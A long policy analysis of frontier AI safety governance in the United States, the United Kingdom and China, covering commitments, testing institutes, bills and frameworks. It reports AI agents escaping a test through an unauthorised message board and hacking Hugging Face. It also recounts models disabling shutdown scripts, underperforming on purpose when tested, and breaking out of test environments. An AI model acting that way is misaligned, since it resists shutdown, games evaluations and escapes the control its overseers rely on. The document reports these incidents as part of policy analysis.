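On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a one-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies' signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk.

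The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
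3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

This is wider in scope than the June order. It covers biological and chemical threats, and the promise about unintended hacking deals with a form of loss of control that the 2025 plan did not mention for American models. The third layer also provides an outside checker, which none of the plan's main safety provisions had. It scores 3 on the commitment test because it also specifies who acts and what they do.

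That score is probably generous. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. The layers do not include a deadline or any result that would require a company to stop. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He defended self-regulation by arguing that it is very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, but that difficulty is a reason for more expertise in government.

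In the months before the agreement, OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the pact as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Some of the companies involved had been calling for slower frontier development.

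Even people who welcomed the agreement disagreed about what it was for. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". David Sacks, an AI adviser to the President, presented the agreement as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. Londono (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the agreement was in many ways a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI open. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

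Pascal's objection seems hard to avoid in OpenAI's case. If the press account is right, staff had already noticed the danger and said so, and executives overrode them. A board committee and an outside auditor might have made it harder to override them. But companies will decide how independent the committee and auditor are, and the public won't necessarily hear when they object.

### The testing centre

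The Joint Commitment would be easier to trust if a strong public body could check the companies' work. CAISI was the obvious candidate, but its position weakened during 2026. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of the centre's parent institute was serving as acting director.

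The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Several companies whose models it might test could spend that much on a single training experiment, although what evaluators can do doesn't depend only on money. OpenAI joined calls for the government to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI is also now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as "ushering in super intelligence". Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report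 to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

On 8 November the Associated Press published a similar account. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but the two reports come from different sources and describe much the same change.

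Supporters of the arrangement argue that closeness to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding. The argument has some merit, because the centre had little of either at the Commerce Department, and the June order gave the main decisions about frontier models to other agencies. Critics worry that political staff could alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Kratsios's role as supervisor adds to this worry, because he also co-wrote a plan whose first aim was American dominance in AI.

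Publishing its research would be the centre's simplest protection against that kind of pressure, but it has stopped doing so. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on how safely AI systems performed had suddenly stopped appearing. The Wilson Center's favourable verdict on evaluation, also from August, therefore rests on earlier reports. The centre's staff may still be testing models, but outsiders now have less information about what they found, or whether anyone acted on it, than in the first year of the plan.

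### What the plan foresaw

The steps since July 2025 fall roughly into those that carried out the plan and those that officials devised in response to events.

| Step | Date | In the plan? | Compulsory for developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests of Chinese models | by August 2026 | yes | no |
| New rule on DNA screening | none public by August 2026 | yes | not aimed at them |
| Major new chip controls | none by August 2026 | yes | not aimed at them |
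| Export control on Mythos/Fable | June 2026 | no | yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 | in part | no |
| Joint Commitment | September 2026 | no | no |
| White House role in running the testing centre | during 2026 | no | no |

The order only partly follows from the plan. The plan included government testing of frontier models in partnership with their developers and more sharing of information about security flaws, but it did not mention an NSA designation, a 30-day window or a group of trusted partners. Anthropic's warning to the White House about three months earlier was probably one of the reasons for the order, although the order doesn't name any model as its cause.

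In the plan's introduction, which the national security think tank CNAS (2025) has republished, the White House promised "constant vigilance" against misuse, theft and unforeseen risks. The promise is too vague to give the White House much credit for foreseeing what followed, even in a general way, because the administration could have cited it equally well if it had only held briefings.

Officials added another body in October. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would head it and that its members would include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The President also commissioned a report on risks from his council of science and technology advisers. These moves suggest that the White House saw AI risk as more urgent than it had when the plan came out, but they did not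 give any agency new power over developers.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could provide that power. By 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they would require.

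Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the lightest of the bills, would set no binding federal safety standards, so its main means of compulsion would be the regulator's power to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials were slow or undecided, a developer could presumably release its model under Trahan's bill, but would have to wait under Schiff's. That difference would matter a great deal with a testing body that has $10 million a year and no permanent head.

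The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could let them see unreleased models that the companies use internally, and it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A California court already has that question before it. Duball reported that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack argue that OpenAI can't use its AI's autonomy as a defense. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Even if the draft became law in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028.

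None of the three would override stronger state laws, which puts them in direct conflict with the administration. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge and tied it to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force solely to fight such laws in court. Two months later the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would replace some of them, as the Wilson Center recounts. The plan's hostility to state rules thus led to a review process and a litigation task force within six months, considerably faster progress than on its promise on DNA screening.

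The proposals will be difficult to enact. President Trump still opposed federal legislation at the September signing, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. House Speaker Mike Johnson said then that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus was elusive. Any bill not enacted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

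## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without legal powers

The UK's testing centre for advanced AI has about eight times the budget of the American one, but both centres can test only what developers agree to share. Labour promised in 2024 to change this by law. Since then ministers have published a 50-point action plan and a progress report and made several statements to Parliament, but have not introduced a bill on frontier models.

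### From the 2021 strategy to a promised law

The 2021 *National AI Strategy* said that the government took the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence seriously, and promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, did not appear until March 2023. In it, the government asked existing regulators to apply five shared principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields rather than starting with a new law.

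That approach suits products that belong to one sector, such as software that reads X-rays, which the medicines regulator can judge. But a frontier model might draft contracts, write software and answer questions about viruses, so no regulator had the job of deciding whether it was too dangerous to release. According to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, there is still no single body that coordinates AI regulation, and developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

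Later in 2023 the government founded its testing institute and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation, which would have added legal requirements. The pledge scores 1 on the commitment test because it names a definite action but no responsible body, date, funding or outside checker.

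The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative programme, made a weaker commitment, only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the government's list of bills did not include one on AI. This scores 0 because a government can always claim that it is still trying. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was more specific. He said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

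### What the 2025 plan recommends

In January 2025 Kyle published the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He had commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor, who made 50 recommendations, mostly about infrastructure, skills, public services and home-grown AI companies. Clifford judged underinvesting and underpreparing to be much riskier than overinvesting and overpreparing. None of his recommendations deals with AI accidents, the release of a dangerous model or loss of control.

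In Recommendation 23, the main one on frontier safety, Clifford asked the government to "continue to support and grow" the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) a month later. He also thought it essential to "act quickly to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated". The table gives scores for these two requests and four others from the plan.

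| Recommendation | Definite elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 23: support and grow the institute | action | 1 |
| 23: clarify quickly how the state will regulate frontier models | none | 0 |
| 29: expand grants for safety research and build tools for checking AI systems | action | 1 |
| 5: reduce the security risks of AI infrastructure | none | 0 |
| 2: expand public research computing at least twentyfold by 2030 | action, date | 2 |
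| 28: make every regulator report yearly on how it has enabled AI-driven growth | body, action, date | 3 |

The request for clarity scores 0 because a minister could satisfy it by announcing that there would be no regulation. The firmest item in the table requires regulators to report each year on the growth they have enabled, but Clifford did not ask them for a similar report on the harm they had prevented.

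Clifford also said that any future law on frontier models should make it a top priority to preserve the trust and collaboration AISI had built up. That trust is useful because a cooperative developer can give testers things that a statute might not list, such as a version of the model without safeguards or time with its engineers. But a law that has to keep developers cooperative can't easily require anything they would refuse.

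### Compute to build

Clifford's first six recommendations are about compute, and nearly all concern its supply. He wanted a ten-year investment plan, a twentyfold expansion of the public AI Research Resource, directors to allocate its capacity, "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning approval for data centres, and partnerships with friendly countries. He divided the compute Britain would need into sovereign, domestic and international, according to who controls the machines and where they are. These categories would not help the government learn what anyone was training on the machines.

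Clifford also reported that frontier models in 2024 used 10,000 times as much computing power in training as those of 2019, or roughly six times more each year, and he expected a similar increase by 2029. He used this growth to argue for backing national champions, though a government worried about catastrophic risk might also see it as a reason to track the largest training runs.

This is also where the government has made the most progress. By January 2026 it had committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion, opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and designated five AI Growth Zones, which it credits with £28.2 billion of investment. AISI had also joined a research programme on secure AI computing, but the programme's stated purpose was to keep Britain's data safe. Developers still have no legal duty to tell the British government about a large training run.

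### Thirty-eight actions out of fifty

The figures on compute come from the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), in which ministers announced that they had met 38 of the 50 actions, or 76%. The government made this count itself, and the report names no outside reviewer. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, presented the count in her foreword, and the department responsible for much of the plan published it.

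The report also does not grade the safety items individually, but refers readers to a public dashboard for progress on each one. Its safety section lists £240 million for AISI, more than 100 researchers, tests of 30 frontier models and ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. These achievements show that the government supported and grew the institute, but the report gives no example of a developer delaying or changing a model because of a test.

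The government made no progress on the other half of recommendation 23. A year after Clifford called for quick action, the progress report does not mention a frontier bill or explain how the government will regulate the most powerful models. A single verdict on recommendation 23 would therefore have to cover both a clear success and a clear failure.

Other regulatory work was at an early stage. Regulators had yet to publish their plans for enabling safe AI innovation, and the government had asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out products that current rules hinder. The government had done more on assurance, which means independent checks that an AI system works as its maker claims. In September 2025, Clark (2025), a junior technology minister, told Parliament about a road map for the assurance industry, and an £11 million fund was due to take its first applications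 in spring 2026. Clark presented assurance largely as a market that would increase trust and attract businesses to the UK.

### What the institute does, and how it gets the models

AISI tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, looks for ways around their safeguards and researches how to keep AI systems under control. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The £240 million came from the government's 2025 Spending Review. Spread over four years, it would be £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million, which is consistent with the eightfold funding gap between AISI and CAISI.

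For that money, ministers get technical evidence that doesn't come from the companies. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement of 7 September 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan cited AISI tests of the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete (Narayan, 2026). That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is about a fivefold increase each year, and the most recent models were well above that trend.

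The institute has also had access to some of the most closely restricted models. In June 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were unavailable worldwide, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test both. In the same exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, another peer said that the institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

All of this depends on companies' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, praises AISI's work as invaluable but notes that it "is not a regulator". In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. Narayan had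 no legal power to stop a release, so in October he could only advise developers, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

AISI's access may also depend on the US government. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. The word "retain" suggests that ministers thought the access was at risk. A broader version of the June export control on Anthropic's system could presumably shut out testers in London even if the developer wanted to give them access.

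*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Its findings are some of the best evidence for regulating frontier developers, but it needs those developers' goodwill to produce more. It is also part of the government and has no statute of its own, so a prime minister can reorganise it without Parliament's approval. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, soon abolished the science and technology department that had housed the institute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*), though the institute itself survived.

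### What became of the frontier bill

The government has not introduced the bill that Kyle described, and by 2026 ministers were arguing for doing without one. In April an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that rules for the "vast majority" of AI systems should apply at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build up evidence about the risks. In May another MP asked how the government was making AI development responsible, and Narayan cited AISI, the assurance industry and regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief).

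The phrase "vast majority" leaves room for an exception for frontier models, which point-of-use regulation suits least. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of one of the company's own tests by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face. A regulator that becomes involved only when a hospital or bank adopts a product would not have overseen that test.

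In a debate on 4 June, one peer said that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer attributed the hesitation to fear of impeding growth, and mentioned Europe as the example ministers had in mind.

After the summer's incidents, Narayan neither promised a frontier bill nor ruled one out. In a letter of 23 September to the business committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later he went a little further in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Neither statement scores a point. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go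 and which risks they should address.

In the same speech Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws protecting child workers achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. Those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has more than 100 experts but no right to enter any premises.

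### The statements of autumn 2026

In his September statement, Narayan told MPs that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. The operators typically gave an agent a task and some rules, then left it to choose how to do the task and work for hours or days.

Three days earlier Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had sent him the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also called it a clear conflict of interest that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

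On 12 October, Narayan (2026) gave the fullest list of measures in a second written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The table sorts the measures by what the minister said about them.

| Measure | What Narayan said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to repair government software | two pilots found and addressed 1,352 flaws in 18 departments | done; extension announced |
| Test the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | AISI is "now conducting" evaluations | under way |
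| Plan for serious incidents involving AI agents | "we are developing our plans" | under way |
| Improve the reporting of near misses | "we are considering" | to be explored |
| Protect essential services against loss of control | "we are considering" | to be explored |
| Verify developers' claims about their systems | "we will explore" | to be explored |

The finished work is useful because repairing government software makes it harder to attack, with or without AI, but it places no requirements on developers. The minister's wording was generally vaguer for measures that came closer to placing a new duty on someone outside government.

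The incident plans may be the most valuable new work. In its plan, the White House treated an AI failure as a kind of cyber incident, whereas British officials are preparing for AI agents that cause serious harm by acting beyond their instructions. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments normally handle. Narayan named the bodies involved, including AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, but gave no date for finishing the plans and did not promise to publish them.

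Narayan tied near misses and loss of control to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan's ideas could make hospitals and utilities safer from misbehaving AI, and he said he would discuss them with "the operators who would need to deliver them". A company that trains a frontier model would probably not be one of those operators. If its AI agents escaped during a test and did no damage, the company might still have no duty to tell anyone.

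Of the proposals in these documents, verification comes closest to compute oversight. Narayan said that reducing risk may increasingly depend on independently checking developers' claims about how they build and run their systems, and suggested that Britain's hardware expertise could help. In principle, chips could record enough about a training run for an inspector to confirm its size without seeing the model. But the government committed only to exploring the idea, with details to follow in the coming months.

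On 30 November Burnham gave the strongest warning yet from a British prime minister, saying that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had asked AISI to publish a briefing on the growing risks, which its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, provided in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

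Burnham's response was mainly international. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Governments would sign up to four principles: AI should stay under human control, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. The compact is an aim that depends on other governments. A smaller promise, that AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, is much firmer. It scores 3 because it names a body, a definite action and a deadline.

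At home, Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government did not publish how the money would be split. Burnham also promised an amendment to the cyber bill, but it would only commit the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention the October ideas on near misses and loss of control when it described the bill, and it did not announce a law on frontier models.

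### Ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, the business committee's report, had come out twelve days earlier, on 18 November. The MPs had opened their inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last.

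The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The table lists them alongside what Narayan offered on 12 October and what Burnham offered on 30 November.

| Gap | What ministers offered |
|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risks | nothing |
| 2. No legal power to get access to models | access by agreement |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | exploring British hardware; a G20 principle |
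| 4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use | nothing |
| 5. No duty to produce safety evidence before release | voluntary evaluation by AISI |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | considering near misses; a G20 principle |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | nothing |
| 8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | nothing |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | nothing |
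| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | nothing |

Ministers offered nothing specific on six of the ten gaps, and nothing compulsory for developers on the other four. The fourth gap covers companies using a powerful model internally before releasing it, when AISI may not know the model exists. The eighth is mostly about open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are public.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on every gap and concluded that no single kind of law would be enough. It proposed combining targeted rules for known risks with a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Companies know exactly what targeted rules require, but such rules miss dangers that nobody listed. A general duty could cover those dangers, although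 a company might not know what it required until a court decided. The MPs also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

The main difficulty is the limited reach of British law. The committee accepted that companies based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds, whose department the committee oversees, made a similar point in early December when he told the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). His party had promised this kind of national law in 2024.

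Reynolds's argument is strong for some of the gaps. Parliament can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, and a developer that disliked a British testing rule could launch its product elsewhere first. The argument is much weaker for companies with staff in Britain. Google DeepMind is based in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have significant offices there. Parliament could protect whistleblowers in those offices, or require reports of accidents there, without making any model's release depend on British approval. By convention the government has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal reply is due by about 18 January 2027.

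## China: state plans, a risk framework and binding rules

Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have generally required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. British ministers promised to create such a power but put it off. The Chinese assessment covers matters such as forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, but it does not have to establish whether the model could help someone make a weapon or escape its operators' control. Chinese officials write about those dangers more openly than the White House did in its 2025 plan, but mostly in documents that do not bind developers.

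### How Chinese policy documents rank

Chinese policy documents have a legal ranking and a political one. In law, statutes from the national legislature outrank regulations from the State Council, the country's cabinet, which outrank ministry measures. In politics, the Communist Party's leadership comes first, so officials may give a plan it has approved more attention than many statutes, although no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the plan.

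| Type of document | Example on AI | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders' instructions | Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | no, but they direct officials |
| Five-year plan | 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | no, but it directs officials |
| State Council plans and opinions | 2017 AI plan; 2025 "AI Plus" opinions | no, but they direct officials |
| Statutes | Cybersecurity Law | yes |
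| Ministry measures | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | yes |
| Recommended national standards | GB/T 45654-2025 on generative AI security | only where a regulator relies on them |
| Guidance from a standards committee | AI Safety Governance Framework | no |

The Party's Central Committee writes detailed guidelines for each five-year plan before the government drafts it (Harris, 2026, *Plenums and Plans in China*). DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls the latest plan a central orienting document for policy through 2030. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's translation, says that it provides "guidance and regulation for the conduct of social actors".

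A general phrase in such a plan can direct officials because ministries are expected to act on it. Five-year plans shape bureaucratic incentives, budgets and regulatory agendas for years, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. The State Council repeated this wording in August. In September a standards committee issued guidelines on emergency response for generative AI, and in March 2026 the wording entered the five-year plan. That same month the planning ministry, the NDRC, promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks.

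Some of this work began before Xi used the phrase. The standards committee published a draft of its guidelines in December 2024, four months before he spoke, and the government's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Xi may have been endorsing work that specialists had already begun, which would still help them finish it.

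### Four plans and their safety passages

The State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* of July 2017 made China one of the first countries with a national AI strategy. The plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI development and a mechanism to monitor AI security and give early warning. By 2025, China was to have its first laws, ethical norms and policies on AI, and the ability to assess and control its safety. The plan's concerns were employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, rather than rogue systems.

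China largely met its goal for AI laws, with early binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Whether it met its goal for assessing and controlling AI safety depends on which dangers are considered.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the government released at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, is mainly for foreign readers. It calls on countries to assess risks promptly, build "a risk testing and evaluation system" and share information about threats and emergencies. The "we" in these sentences refers to the whole world, so no Chinese ministry is responsible for any of these tasks.

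A month later the State Council published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, a programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The council called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. It listed opaque models, hallucinations (confident false answers) and algorithmic discrimination as risks, but not weapons or loss of control.

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives more detail in a section on regulation. The government will strengthen algorithm registration, security assessment and a framework for "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response", and will manage AI risks throughout a system's life. As AI Safety in China points out, the only dangers the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Yet the plan also encourages exploring routes to general AI, a goal that had hardly appeared in major national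 policy documents before.

| Passage | Definite elements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: first AI laws and a safety assessment capability by 2025 | action, date | 2 |
| July 2025: build a system for testing and evaluating risk | action | 1 |
| August 2025: establish monitoring, warning and emergency response | action | 1 |
| 2026: strengthen a framework for the same three things | none | 0 |
| *2017: core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030* | action, date | 2 |
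| *August 2025: smart devices and AI agents at over 90% penetration by 2030* | action, date | 2 |

The five-year plan has the most authority of the four but the lowest score. "Strengthen" gets no point, just as "explore" gets none in the US plan. A generous grader might add a point for the five-year plan's end date of 2030. The commitment test probably undervalues Chinese plans, since their drafters expect ministries and standards bodies to supply the details later. Still, the plans alone give outsiders little to check.

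The adoption targets in italics don't score much higher, but it is easy to tell when a numerical target has been missed. "AI Plus" also has an interim target of 70% for 2027. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* gives the 2030 goal as AI in 90% of the economy, apparently a loose paraphrase of the target for devices and agents. In March 2026 the head of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce over 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the State Council set in 2017.

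Officials closely track AI adoption. By November 2026, 34 newly selected smart factories had developed more than 1,000 industrial AI agents, according to *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by the state news agency Xinhua. The review has no comparable count of models tested for dangerous abilities.

The five-year plan's provisions on compute are mostly about supply, including feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. The plan also promises stronger nationwide "monitoring and scheduling of computing power" to match spare machines with users. Because this system would track how busy data centres are, the government could adapt it to detect unusually large training runs, though the plan doesn't propose this.

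### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, published the first version in September 2024, a second in September 2025 and a third in September 2026.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses version 2.0 of the framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. Version 2.0 warns that people could lose control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", because models learn from broad data and can retrieve more, and that extremists might exploit this. It proposes keeping sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. It also warns that openly published models make it easier for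 criminals to train malicious ones, but offers little against this beyond stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

On loss of control, the first version had already warned that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence as the start of that sequence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The framework recommended that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that crosses a set limit. It works only if the system can't disable it, and by 2026 that was doubtful.

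The framework also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European standards project, lists three criteria for the grading: the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use. None is a training-compute threshold. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) recorded that version 1.0 had suggested duties for systems above computing thresholds still to be set. GCSP's opinion piece *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) puts a special Chinese tier near 10²⁶ operations, but that figure doesn't fit the criteria SESEC lists and shouldn't be treated as a rule that developers face.

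None of this binds developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a "toolbox" and distinguishes it from hard law. The call for human control at critical stages scores 1 on the commitment test because it names a definite action.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more specific about how models misbehave. It describes models that refused to shut down and disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 also raises the question of whether self-improving AI could exceed humans' ability to predict and control it. It calls for active study of shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks, though the same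 passage names innovation as the first priority.

### What developers must do

The main compulsory rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the CAC brought into force in August 2023. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) says a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

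A recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests covering 31 categories of risk. In a 2024 forerunner, TC260 asked providers to test their models on questions sampled from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. A provider can pass tests like these by training a model to decline. The tests don't measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker who got around its refusals, or what it would do as an agent with access to a computer.

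This duty scores 4 on the commitment test because it has a regulator, an action, a point in time (before launch) and legal force. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, so outsiders can't check the assessments. President Biden's 2023 reporting duty also scores 4, but the Chinese rule goes further by making launch depend on approval. However, the approval requirement covers different dangers and applies only once a company offers a service to the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it privately without triggering the assessment.

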